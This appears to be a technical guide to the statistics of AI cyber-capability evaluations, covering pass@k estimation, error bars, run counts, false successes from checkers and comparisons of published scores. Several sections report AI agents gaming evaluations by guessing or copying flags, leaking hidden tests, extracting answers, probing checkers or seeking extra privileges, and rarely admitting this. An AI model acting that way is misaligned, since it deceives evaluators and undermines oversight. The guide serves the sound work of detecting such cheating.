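On a set of mathematics problems generated from templates, ρ was about 0.74. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 9.2 points when the problems came from ten templates, compared with 2.7 points when they came from 100 templates. With ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only about half the time. The effect was much weaker on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, where 40 tasks from two code repositories gave about as much precision as 26 tasks chosen at random.

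Nobody seems to have measured ρ for security tasks, but these tasks often come from a shared source, such as one competition or one program, which can make their results correlated. All 14 flaws in *HonestCyberEval* are in the same web server, so its results can't show how much scores would vary across other programs. Qiu found that ten randomly chosen earlier submissions predicted the effect for a typical new one to within a few percent, as long as the tasks came from at least two repositories. An evaluator with logs from older models could try using them to plan a security evaluation in the same way.

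### Putting error bars on a whole evaluation

AISI's time-horizon charts use a hierarchical bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the results. For a set of tasks with several runs each, it works like this:

1. Draw as many tasks as the set contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. For each task drawn, draw its runs in the same way.
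3. Calculate the score from this artificial set of results.
4. Repeat many times (AISI uses 1,000) and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

Drawing tasks first keeps each task's runs together, so the error bars reflect how few tasks there are. But the second step, resampling the runs within each task, biases pass@k. If three of a task's ten runs succeeded, the number of successes varies between resamples in the proportions shown in the first table. The resampled pass@5 therefore averages 0.832 instead of 0.917, the same bias the shortcut has. Resampling whole tasks, each with its original runs and pass@k, avoids this. The differences between tasks already include the noise from their runs, so the second step is unnecessary if the claim is about similar tasks.

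A bootstrap only resamples observed results, so if every run of every task failed, every resample will fail too. Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals were too narrow for small sets, and Qiu found that resampling by source broke down when a set had only a few sources. For a small set with several runs per task, Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian model that represents the groups explicitly. NIST uses a related method, the generalized linear mixed model, which estimates the difficulty of each question along with the ability of each model. This gives narrower intervals but requires more assumptions, some of which the evaluator can check.

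Accurate confidence intervals are still harder to obtain for pass@k with a large *k* than for pass@1. When Qiu widened the ordinary intervals to allow for shared sources, the pass@1 intervals became roughly right, but the pass@16 intervals still contained the true score only 76% of the time in the most concentrated design.

### Runs that learn, and runs that stop early

The pass@k formula ignores the order of the runs. This is reasonable if each run starts fresh with the same chance of success, but wrong if later runs benefit from earlier ones. Suppose a model takes notes after every failure, fails three times and then succeeds twice. The formula gives a pass@2 of 70%, because seven of the ten possible pairs include the fourth or fifth run. But the model had notes from three failures by then. A model that starts without notes and gets only two runs would have notes from at most one failure,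 and in this series the first two runs both failed.

To measure a method like the prompt rewriting of Wei and colleagues, the evaluator has to repeat the whole series of runs from the beginning and record the share of series that contain a success by the *k*th run. Ten series of five runs take about as much work as 50 independent runs but yield only ten observations. The formula remains valid when there is self-correction within a run, provided that the next run starts with no memory of the previous one.

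Some evaluators stop working on a task as soon as one run succeeds. This saves money but makes the success rate easy to miscalculate. Suppose every task has a single-run success rate of 30% and the evaluator allows up to three runs. A task solved on the first run scores one out of one, on the second one out of two, and on the third one out of three. The average score across all tasks would be about 45%, because each successful series ends before any later failures could lower its score.

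Dividing total successes by total runs avoids that error if the tasks are equally hard. Otherwise it makes the opposite error and underestimates pass@1, because hard tasks use more runs and so get more weight. With a limit of ten runs per task, the set with three certain successes and seven certain failures would produce three successes in 73 runs, or 4%, although its true pass@1 is 30%.

Every task gets a first run, whatever happens afterwards, so the share of first runs that succeed is an unbiased estimate of pass@1. Likewise, the share of tasks solved within the first *j* runs is an unbiased estimate of pass@*j*, for *j* up to the run limit. The evaluator loses precision, because each task now contributes a single yes or no.

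### Extrapolating to more runs than anyone made

An attacker may be able to afford far more runs than the evaluator, so researchers have looked for curves that extend pass@k to larger values of *k*. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, sampled up to 10,000 answers per problem in mathematics and programming. They found that the share of problems solved at least once, *c*, often followed

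*c* ≈ exp(*akᵇ*),

where *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the data, both negative when the share rises towards 100%. The gains could be huge. One small model went from solving 0.02% of a set of competition problems with one try to 7.1% with 10,000. But Brown and colleagues note that some of the curves fitted poorly, most obviously on a set of formal proofs.

The smooth curve does not show what happens on each task. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains that the chance of failing all *k* attempts at one task is (1 − *p*)ᵏ, which falls exponentially. The average failure rate over many tasks can fall much more slowly if a few of them have a tiny chance of success. At large *k*, the model has solved nearly all the others, so those few determine the shape of the curve. The paper also shows that the power law appears only if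 the distribution of success rates has a particular shape near zero. One model in its jailbreaking data, on which every prompt succeeded within the permitted number of tries, did not have that distribution and did not follow the power law.

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, criticise the usual practice of fitting the curve by drawing a straight line through the logarithms of pass@1, pass@2 and so on. All these points come from the same runs, so they are not independent, and some are much noisier than others. The trend at small *k* may also be only weakly related to the trend at large *k*. Some of the fitted lines predicted success rates above 100%.

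They fit a beta distribution to the success rates of the tasks instead, a flexible family of curves with two parameters, α and β. The predicted score is then

pass@k = 1 − B(α, β + *k*) / B(α, β),

where B is the beta function. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, both parameters are 1 and the prediction is simply *k*/(*k* + 1), so pass@1 is 50% and pass@10 is 91%. The fitting method allows different numbers of runs per task, and it remains valid when the evaluator uses past results to decide where to make the next run. Kazdan and colleagues spend most of their budget on the hardest problems, and their predictions came closer to the truth than the earlier methods on programming, mathematics and jailbreaking data.

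None of that data came from agents working on long security tasks. The method also assumes that every task has some chance of success. Wei and colleagues removed ten of the 100 tasks in InterCode CTF because they were unsolvable. If they had kept those tasks, a beta distribution would have predicted that the model would eventually solve them.

A deeper problem is that we have little evidence about the tasks that matter most, which are the ones the model has not yet solved. Suppose a model attempts each of ten tasks ten times, solving three every time and the other seven never. Those seven might be impossible, or the model might solve each of them in 1% of runs. In the second case, there would still be about a 50% chance that all 70 runs on those tasks fail. Yet pass@100 would be 30% in the first case and 74% in the second. Fitting a different curve to the 100 runs cannot show which case is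 true.

A curve in *k* does not predict the effect of a larger token budget. Jorgensen and colleagues found that longer runs and more runs scale differently.

### When every run has to succeed

Pass@k counts one success as enough. In other security work one failure is too many, and the useful measure is the chance that all *k* runs succeed. The estimator is the mirror image of the first one. It counts the groups that contain only successes:

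C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*).

With three successes in ten runs, the estimated chance that every attempt succeeds is 6.7% for two attempts and 0.8% for three. For four or more, the estimate is zero because only three runs succeeded.

For a given average success rate, variation between tasks raises this score, whereas it lowers pass@k. If the model solves each of ten tasks 30% of the time, its chance of solving a given task ten times in a row is less than one in 100,000. If it always solves three of the tasks and never solves the other seven, the score is 30%. A high pass@k with a very low score on this measure therefore indicates that the model can do many things occasionally. Similar scores on both indicate that it does a smaller number of things reliably.

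| Security question | Measure |
|---|---|
| Can an attacker produce a working exploit on a local copy that they can reset? | At least one of *k* runs succeeds |
| Will an attack work on a live target that allows one try? | pass@1 |
| Will an automated defender handle the same kind of incident correctly every time? | All *k* runs succeed |
| Will a safeguard hold against *k* attempts to get past it? | All *k* runs succeed, counting each blocked attempt as a success |

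The requirement in the last row can be hard to meet. A safeguard that independently blocks 99% of attempts has only a 37% chance of blocking 100 in a row. A defender who wants a 99% chance of ten correct responses in a row needs a tool that is right about 99.9% of the time. Showing that level of accuracy with 95% confidence takes nearly 3,000 runs without a mistake.

### Choosing *n*

The number of runs must be at least the largest *k* in the planned report. With exactly *k* runs, the pass@k estimate for a task can only be 0 or 1, and Kazdan and colleagues show that its variance is (1 − *p*)ᵏ − (1 − *p*)²ᵏ. The standard deviation can be as high as 0.5, and extra runs reduce it, quickly at first.

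The table gives the worst case for any mix of task difficulties when *k* is about five or more. The margins use the normal approximation, which is good enough for planning, and apply to claims about the same 40 tasks.

| Runs per task | Largest standard deviation for one task | 95% margin for 40 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| *k* | 0.50 | ±15 points |
| 2*k* | 0.33 | ±10 points |
| 3*k* | 0.26 | ±8 points |
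| 5*k* | 0.20 | ±6 points |
| 10*k* | 0.14 | ±4 points |

An evaluator can then choose *n* as follows.

1. Decide whether the claim is about these tasks or about tasks like them. For the wider claim, the worst-case margin stays at 15 points with 40 tasks, no matter how many runs there are. It takes about 100 tasks, preferably from many sources, to bring it down to 10 points.

2. For a claim about these tasks, make at least 2*k* runs of each and use the table to decide whether to make more. If only pass@1 matters, about 100 runs in total, spread evenly over the tasks, give a margin of 10 points or better.

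3. To claim that a model can't do a task, use a stricter rule. Suppose the evaluator wants to say with 95% confidence that an attacker with *k* runs has less than a 10% chance of success. Since 0.9²⁸·⁵ is just under 0.05, this takes about 28.5*k* runs without a success, or 285 runs for an attacker who makes ten.

4. Fix the number of runs in advance, and don't stop at the first success. Extra runs on unsolved tasks are useful for the stricter rule, but they should stay out of the average score, because a second chance only for the failures would push it up.

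For pass@10 on 40 tasks with a margin of 10 points, this means 20 runs per task, or 800 in total. AISI's runs of up to 50 million tokens cost roughly $10 each on average, so 800 runs at that price would cost about $8,000. Extending the claim to similar tasks with the same margin would take 100 tasks with ten runs each. This would add only $2,000 for computation, but would also require building 60 more tasks.

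## Making sure that successes found over many attempts are real

Measures such as pass@k count a task as solved if the checker accepts any of the runs, so an error rate that barely affects one run can make the result of 30 unreliable. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts 2% of failed runs, and a model can't solve a certain task at all. Over 30 runs, the checker will still accept at least one about 45% of the time (1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.45), and the task will count as solved.

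If the checker wrongly accepts a share ε of failed runs, the chance of at least one false success in *k* failed runs is 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. *Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models* (2026) uses this formula for image generators, where fallible software judges the images. In a security evaluation, suppose a model always solves ten of 40 tasks and never solves the rest. Its true pass@1 and pass@30 are both 25%. If the checker accepts 2% of failed runs, the evaluator would measure a pass@1 of 26.5% and a pass@30 of 59%, and might conclude that repeated attempts more than double the model's ability. If the 2% applies to each submission and the model makes three per run, a task it can never solve has an 84% chance of counting as solved within 30 runs.

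Wrongly rejecting correct answers usually does less harm, because the model may succeed again in another run. The exception is a checker that rejects every correct answer to a task.

Errors often cluster on a few badly built tasks, but these calculations assume that they occur at random. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which introduces a family of open models, includes an audit of eight runs on each of 89 command-line tasks. A judge model reviewed the 500 runs that had passed and flagged 24 as exploiting something in the environment. All 24 were on ten tasks, so they could have raised the share of tasks solved at least once by at most 11 percentage points, compared with 27 if each had been on a different task.

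### Why late successes deserve more suspicion

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied this problem in programming. They accepted programs that passed the limited tests supplied with two sets of short coding tasks, then ran those programs through much larger sets of hidden tests. Weaker models produced more programs that passed the supplied tests but failed the hidden ones. Some of these models would not have matched the accuracy of a single answer from GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts.

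The share of false successes also rose with the number of attempts, although each attempt was independent. The model solves most easy tasks early, so later successes come mostly from hard tasks, where wrong answers are more common. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a simple mathematical model based on Llama 3.1 8B. In it, 58% of tasks are easy, Llama's success rate per attempt is 87% on easy tasks and 13% on hard ones, and the checker accepts a quarter of wrong answers. Of the answers accepted on the first attempt, 16% are wrong. This rises to 42% for answers first accepted on the second attempt and 58% on the third, then levels off at about 63%.

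The study also assigned a penalty to each false success. When the penalty was four times the benefit of a true success, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in the comparison. These were older models writing short programs, so the numbers don't apply to security agents, but late successes are less reliable for security agents for the same reason.

Later work in mathematics supports this. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), human experts rechecked accepted answers and found more false ones among problems that had taken more attempts. Language models acting as judges underestimated the error. Asking the same checker again may not help much, since it can repeat its mistake. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) includes this correlation between repeated checks in its method for dividing computation between producing and checking answers.

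An evaluator could require two successes before counting a task as solved. In the opening example, this cuts the chance of a false "solved" from 45% to 12%. But if a model truly succeeds in 5% of runs, it also cuts the chance of detecting this ability in 30 runs from 79% to 45%. Safety evaluators often care most about rare successes, so examining them is better than discarding them.

### Exploits that run and bug reports that someone must read

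A program can usually test an exploit by running it, but a model searching unfamiliar code for bugs may produce only a written claim that somebody has to judge.

Heelan (2025), in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability*, ran OpenAI's o3 100 times on about 3,300 lines of a file-sharing server in the Linux kernel. The code contained a flaw that Heelan had already found by hand. o3 found it in 8 runs and reported no bug in 66. Heelan also counted 28 false reports. (These figures add up to 102, perhaps because some runs produced more than one report.)

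An evaluator who knows the answer would measure a pass@1 of 8% and would see at least one success in ten runs 58% of the time. Someone who didn't know the answer would have to investigate 36 reports, of which 8 were right. A majority vote would not help them, because most runs found nothing.

Heelan then gave o3 about 12,000 lines, and it found the known flaw in only 1 of 100 runs. But the other reports included a similar flaw that Heelan hadn't known about. A checker that looked only for the known flaw would have recorded that report as a failure. Heelan put the ratio of signal to noise at about 1 to 50. These are 2025 results from a model without tools, and current models may well do better.

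Replying to a reader, Heelan argued that it wouldn't matter if 99% of the output were nonsense, as long as there was some way to verify it. Dolan-Gavitt explains why that verification has to be very accurate in *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, a talk about work at the security company XBOW. Suppose a medical test is 99% accurate and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Among a million people, the test correctly identifies 99 of the 100 who are ill and wrongly flags about 10,000 who are healthy, so only about 1% of the positive results are true. Vulnerabilities are rare too, so a checker that seems accurate can still produce mostly false alarms.

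Letting the agent run commands doesn't solve this. In one of Dolan-Gavitt's examples, an agent made a quoting mistake and read the password file on its own machine instead of the target's. His solution is to make the agent supply evidence and have ordinary code check it. One method is to plant a canary, a long random string, where an attacker shouldn't be able to reach it. An agent that returns the string has almost certainly broken in.

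In one project, XBOW tested each application for up to four kinds of flaw, attacking it 100 times for each kind. Over 400 runs, even a checker that wrongly accepted only one failed attack in a thousand would report flaws in a third of the applications that had none.

Agents can also fool checkers written in ordinary code. Dolan-Gavitt describes three times when an agent satisfied a checker for one type of web flaw without finding such a flaw, each time because of an oversight in the checker. Canaries were harder to cheat, but they can't show whether access was forbidden. For example, some home storage applications deliberately let their users read any file on the server. Requiring stricter evidence can also mean missing real flaws, because an agent that has found one may fail to supply the evidence.

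A model can succeed at an exploit without using the vulnerability the test intended. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Claude Mythos Preview captured 226 flags on *ExploitGym*, but only 157 by exploiting the intended vulnerability. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 36 and 15. The benchmark credits only the lower figure, using a model to judge whether each exploit used the intended vulnerability. The lower figure is the right one for a claim about exploiting particular flaws, but the higher figure is also informative because an attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked.

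### ExploitBench's checks

*ExploitBench* does all its scoring with ordinary code. It gives the agent a known flaw in V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser, along with the patch that fixed it. The agent can submit any number of times within 300 turns. This creates many chances for a false success, so the benchmark needs an extremely low error rate and combines several checks to get it.

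| Check | How it works | False success it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Graded capabilities | A separate test for each of 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice | A crash that passes for a complete exploit |
| Comparison with a patched build | The checker runs the input on versions with and without the flaw | A crash that has nothing to do with the flaw |
| Challenge and response | The exploit must perform an action on a new random value, such as reading it from memory | A claim of success, or a guessed value |
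| Randomized replay | The checker repeats the test three times with different memory layouts, and all three must succeed | A memory address copied from an earlier try or a published write-up |
| Clean checking environment | Each check uses untouched copies of the program and a new working directory | A modified target, or files left by an earlier submission |
| Transcript scan | A program searches the logs afterwards for signs of cheating | Tampering that the other checks missed |

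The random values make guessing hopeless. One test uses a 32-bit number, which has about 4.3 billion possible values. A million blind guesses would have a 0.02% chance of passing a single round, and the submission has to pass three.

The transcript scan covered 615 runs and found 429 submissions with a memory address written directly into them. None received credit, because the addresses changed between rounds. The scan also found 19 serious attempts by agents to inspect the checker or gain extra privileges, and two attempts to write outside their permitted directory, all of which the environment blocked. The developers had already closed two loopholes from early prototypes, which involved reading the secret values from disk and making a normal exit look like a crash.

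Because the benchmark requires success in all three rounds, a real exploit that works half the time would pass only one time in eight. That is acceptable for a benchmark meant to measure reliable exploits, but an evaluator interested in attackers who can retry might count two successes in three as a pass. The lowest levels are also less informative than the highest, because many of the patches come with a test that already triggers part of the flaw.

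### Guessed flags, leaked answers and other shortcuts

In late 2025, CAISI, the part of NIST that evaluates AI models, published examples of models cheating, taken from its own logs. On Cybench, every model it checked had tried to guess flags from the wording of a challenge, some in most of their runs, and no guess succeeded. But GPT-5 solved three challenges and o3 solved one by finding flags or walkthroughs online. Agents also found a solution that someone had accidentally left in a configuration file.

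*CTFusion* found 71 cheating attempts in the logs of agents solving capture-the-flag tasks. The agent copied a flag in 63 of them and searched for a write-up in the other 8. One software package gave agents access to every flag in the benchmark. An agent with web access solved 24.1% of the tasks, compared with 12.6% for the original version, though some of the gain may have come from legitimate research. In a separate comparison, a version meant to prevent cheating lowered GPT-4.1's pass@3 from 14.4% to 9.4%.

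More runs make leaks like these more damaging, because the agent needs to find the answer only once. Incomplete resets create a similar problem. If one run leaves a flag in a shared folder, every later run can pick it up. Some checkers test for an effect on the target, such as a new file. If an earlier run created that file and nobody removed it, the next run could get credit for doing nothing. These runs are no longer independent, so the pass@k formula doesn't apply to them either.

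An agent can also cause the effect that the checker looks for without doing the task. CAISI found this on a benchmark that required agents to exploit known flaws in web servers. Several models passed tasks by other means, in one case by overwhelming a server with data, instead of using the flaw, to make it stop responding. Different models found the same loopholes, so comparing their results would not have exposed the problem.

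Asking a model whether it cheated is an unreliable way to find out. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that in AISI's experiments, models called their behaviour wrong in fewer than half of cases. One attempt, during a task that a configuration error had made impossible, set off a security alert. AISI reviews transcripts by hand for all its published capability evaluations and knows of no successful cheating in the results it reports.

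Even a careful review may miss some cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants shortcuts in command-line tasks and records when an agent uses them. Every detection is genuine, but the method misses any shortcut the researchers didn't plant, so the true rate of cheating could be higher.

### Scoring runs that cheated

How an evaluator scores the cheating it finds can matter more than anything else in the evaluation. In June, while testing GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks that were not specific to security, METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of scaffold. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

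METR calculated the model's time horizon at a 50% success rate in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR considers none of them a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may understate what the model can do, because it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding the runs with cheating left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that mattered most to the estimate. METR also notes that the wording of the prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

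The same choice had a much smaller effect in *K2-Horizon*, where counting the 24 flagged passes as failures lowered the score from 70.2% to 66.9%. An evaluator can't know how much the rule will matter until they have reviewed the runs, which is a good reason to choose it beforehand.

The rule also has to cover successes that involve no deliberate cheating. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) separates exploiting a known weakness in the scoring from getting an undeserved pass because the task or checker was faulty. The distinction matters for claims about the model's honesty, but a capability score should exclude both kinds of success.

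### A checking procedure

1. Make guessing hopeless across the whole evaluation. An answer that blind guessing finds in one run out of ten will turn up within ten runs about 65% of the time. Use long random flags where possible, create new ones for each run, and limit submissions where the answer has to be short.

2. Restore everything the agent could have changed before the next run, including the target, shared folders and any accounts it created. Keep solutions and scoring code out of its reach, and block internet access unless the task needs it.

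3. Test the checker on targets with the flaw removed, where any success needs an explanation. This is useful for finding loopholes, but it can't prove that a checker is safe for many runs. After 150 failed runs with no false success, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 2%, which is the rate that produced a false "solved" 45% of the time in 30 runs.

4. Replay every winning submission on a clean target with new random values. Decide in advance how often it has to work. One success in several replays may be enough to show that an exploit is possible, while a claim about a live target that allows one try needs the full success rate. For a written bug report, have someone reproduce the flaw or confirm it in the code.

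5. Review the transcripts of successful runs, starting with tasks that the model solved only once or twice in many runs. CAISI recommends using AI tools to help, since spot checks can miss rare cheating. A random sample of 20 of *K2-Horizon*'s 500 passes would have missed all 24 flagged ones more than a third of the time. A person should confirm what the tool flags and also read some of the runs it clears.

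6. State the rule for disqualified runs before testing. Counting them as failures is a sensible default, with the number of disqualified runs and the score under the other rules published beside it. If the task itself was faulty, repair it and repeat all its runs for every model. Repeating only the disqualified runs would give a second chance to the models that had cheated.

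## Comparing published scores obtained under different allowances

In 2024 and 2025, evaluators gave new models very different numbers of tries at security tasks. Wei and colleagues list 10 runs per task for the joint UK and US government report on OpenAI's o1, 12 for OpenAI's evaluation of o3 and o4-mini, and 30 for Anthropic's evaluation of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If a model solves a task in 5% of runs, its chance of at least one success is 40% with 10 runs, 46% with 12 and 79% with 30. The difference between 10 and 12 runs is small on such a task, but 30 runs would make the same model look almost twice as capable as 10 would.

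Scores published in 2026 also differ in their time limits, token limits, safeguards and tasks, and evaluators often leave some of these details out.

### What evaluators allowed in 2026

Several developers use the CyberGym benchmark in their reports on new models. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,507 known flaws from 188 software projects. The agent gets the source code and a short description of a flaw, and has to write an input that crashes the flawed version of the program but not the repaired one. It has up to 100 turns and can submit inputs repeatedly and see how the program reacts, so a pass@1 score can include many submissions. Claude Sonnet 4 did best in the main comparison, with 17.9%. *Section 3*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists a pass@1 of 83% for that newer model.

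In *ExploitGym*, the agent has one run of up to two hours on each of 898 known flaws. It develops the exploit on its own machine and sends it to a separate target, which the agent can reset.

The number of runs varies from test to test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI made five runs per flaw on ExploitBench and four per task on SRE-Bench, a set of 262 reverse-engineering tasks. For ExploitGym, it removed the time limit and set a token limit, but it doesn't state the size of that limit or the number of runs. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports an ExploitGym score of 42.4% for Astra.

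Irregular tested the same model on CyScenarioBench, a set of ten multi-stage attack scenarios. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives the average success rate and the number of scenarios the model solved at least once, but not the number of runs.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* used five runs of up to 50 million tokens on the institute's harder capture-the-flag tasks and ten runs of up to 100 million on The Last Ones. AISI has since built a harder range, Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no planted way in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, but two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, solved it in every run they completed.

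In the table, "not stated" means that the source doesn't give the detail for that test.

| Source | Test and model | Runs per task | *k* reported | Limit per run | Feedback | Safeguards | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | CyberGym, Claude Sonnet 4 | 1, apparently | 1 | 100 turns | Program output | Not stated | 17.9% |
| *Section 3* | CyberGym, Claude Mythos Preview | Not stated | 1 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 83% |
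| *ExploitGym* | ExploitGym, Claude Mythos Preview | 1 | 1 | 2 hours | Resettable target | Off | 17.5% (157 of 898) |
| *ExploitGym* | ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 hours | Resettable target | Off | 13.4% (120 of 898) |
| *ExploitGym* | ExploitGym, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 1 | 2 hours | Resettable target | Unclear | 1.3% (12 of 898) |
| OpenAI | ExploitGym, GPT-6 Astra | Not stated | Not stated | Tokens, amount not stated | Restricted target | Not stated | 42.4% of 869 |
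| OpenAI | ExploitBench, GPT-6 Astra | 5 | 5 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 100% |
| OpenAI | SRE-Bench, GPT-6 Astra | 4 | 1 and 4 | Not stated | Model's own tests | Not stated | 99.2% (pass@4) |
| Irregular | CyScenarioBench, GPT-6 Astra | Not stated | 1 and "at least once" | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 59% average; 9 of 10 at least once |
| AISI | Expert capture-the-flag tasks, Claude Mythos Preview | 5 | 1 | 50 million tokens | Not stated | Not stated | 73% |
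| AISI | The Last Ones, first Mythos Preview checkpoint | 10 | 1 | 100 million tokens | Not stated | Not stated | 3 of 10 runs |
| AISI | The Last Ones, later Mythos Preview checkpoint | 10 | 1 | 100 million tokens | Not stated | Not stated | 6 of 10 runs |
| Help Net Security | Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra | Not stated | 1 | Not stated | Not stated | Off | Every completed run |

Only the *ExploitGym* rows for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have no gaps. Readers can sometimes fill a gap from another document. For example, McFadyen and colleagues' data from The Last Ones came only from runs with correctness feedback, a detail missing from AISI's posts about Mythos Preview.

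Safeguards can affect a score more than anything else in the table. When *ExploitGym* turned OpenAI's default filters back on for GPT-5.5, the model's score fell from 120 to 0. The filters blocked every attempt, 88.2% of them before the model had used a tool. It is unclear whether filters were active for the Gemini row, because the special-access programmes that removed them were OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

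Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as the same model with different safeguards, so a gap between their scores on a security test would show the effect of the safeguards.

### Three in ten and six in ten

AISI tested two checkpoints (saved versions) of Mythos Preview on the range The Last Ones with the same number of runs and the same token limit, so the results should be easy to compare. The first checkpoint completed the range in three of ten runs, and the later one in six. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* presents this increase as part of the new version's biggest gains.

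The exact 95% intervals are 7% to 65% for the first checkpoint and 26% to 88% for the later one, so any success rate between 26% and 65% fits both. Fisher's exact test compares the checkpoints more directly. If both were equally good and the total were fixed at nine successes in twenty runs, the successes would divide at least as unevenly as three and six 37% of the time (*p* ≈ 0.37). The success rate may have doubled, but these counts are also compatible with no change.

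AISI would have needed roughly 42 runs of each checkpoint, or up to 8.4 billion tokens in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 30% to 60%.

Results on AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, also suggest that the later checkpoint was better. It completed the range in three of ten runs, and the first checkpoint never completed it. AISI doesn't say how many runs the first checkpoint had on that range. If it also had ten, a difference this large would appear about 21% of the time between equally good models. The results from both ranges together are stronger evidence than either alone, but still not conclusive.

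AISI was more cautious about a later result. According to a passage from Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5, cited in onyxdigital's *It was in the system card*, the model completed The Last Ones in eight of ten runs, and AISI called this comparable to Mythos Preview. Fisher's test supports that wording for the later Mythos Preview checkpoint (*p* ≈ 0.63), but the difference from the first checkpoint is borderline (*p* ≈ 0.07).

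Each run starts on a fresh copy of the network, so the success rate of three in ten is an estimate of the chance that a single intrusion succeeds, not the result of ten tries at one company. An attacker who could reset the network would have about a 66% chance of succeeding within three tries (1 − 0.7³). If the defenders shut the attacker out after the first failure, the chance would stay at 30%. Even 30% is probably too high for a well-defended network, because the range had no active defenders and AISI didn't penalise actions that would set off alarms.

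### Two ExploitGym scores that don't match

Mythos Preview scored 17.5% on ExploitGym and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4%. Both figures appear to measure the share of known flaws that a model can turn into working attacks, but the two tests differed in several ways, and a reader can adjust for only some of them. The scores therefore don't establish that Astra is more than twice as capable.

OpenAI used an updated version of the benchmark with 869 tasks, 29 fewer than the original. Mythos Preview's score on the remaining tasks would be 18.1% if it had failed all 29 of the missing ones, and 14.7% if it had solved them all. The change of tasks therefore explains very little of the gap.

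Mythos Preview had two hours per task and ran out of time on 24% of them, whereas OpenAI set no time limit. In separate runs with a six-hour limit, Mythos Preview solved 204 of the 898 tasks (22.7%) and was still finding new solutions near the end. Its rate on the smaller set of tasks would be at most 23.5%. The longer limit reduces the gap from 25 points to about 19.

*ExploitGym* gave each model one run per task. The system card doesn't make clear whether OpenAI also made one run, averaged several, or credited a task when any of several runs succeeded. Only the last method would in itself raise Astra's score and require an adjustment.

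OpenAI's version kept the agent offline and stopped it from installing software during a run, which could have lowered Astra's score. Mythos Preview's prompt included extra instructions that the other models in *ExploitGym* didn't get.

Astra may well be the stronger model, but nobody can calculate how much stronger from these two scores. A better comparison is with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI includes in the same system card and which Astra beat on ExploitGym.

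The six-hour runs also show a problem with adjusting for time limits. Two hours into them, Mythos Preview had solved 127 tasks, compared with 157 in the original two-hour runs, so a two-hour score read from the six-hour curve would have been too low by more than three percentage points. If only luck separated the two sets of runs, a gap of 30 or more tasks would appear at most about one time in twenty. The model may have worked differently with more time available, which is the risk METR describes in reading low-budget scores from long runs, or the setup may have differed in some other way.

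### Converting scores to a common *k*

A reader needs the number of successes on every task to convert a score exactly. With those counts, the reader could calculate pass@10 from both OpenAI's 16 runs per task and Anthropic's 30, and compare the results with a pass@10 from the joint report on o1 if the tasks and the other allowances matched.

The Last Ones is a single task, so AISI's counts are enough to calculate the chance that at least one of two runs succeeds. That chance is 53% for the first Mythos Preview checkpoint, 87% for the later one and 98% for Claude Opus 5. All the uncertainty in the counts carries over to these figures.

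Without counts for each task, a reader can only find a range. Suppose the published score is *y* for *K* runs, the reader wants the score for *k* runs, and *r* = *k*/*K*. The answer lies between

*y* and 1 − (1 − *y*)ʳ.

The range is wide, as it is for o3-mini's single-run score on *HonestCyberEval*, because the published figure doesn't show how difficulty varies between tasks. The formula treats that figure as exact and assumes that runs are independent.

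For a model with a pass@12 of 60%, the ranges are:

| Score wanted | Possible range |
|---|---|
| pass@1 | 7% to 60% |
| pass@10 | 53% to 60% |
| pass@30 | 60% to 90% |

A pass@12 is thus a fair substitute for a pass@10, and almost useless for estimating a pass@1.

Even wide ranges can sometimes show which model is better. On SRE-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol had a pass@4 of 68.7% and Astra had 99.2%. The formula puts Sol's pass@1 between 25% and 69%, and Astra's between 70% and 99%. These ranges don't overlap, so Astra was probably better in single runs too, however the difficulty varied between tasks. OpenAI also reports pass@1 for this benchmark, so readers don't have to rely on the ranges.

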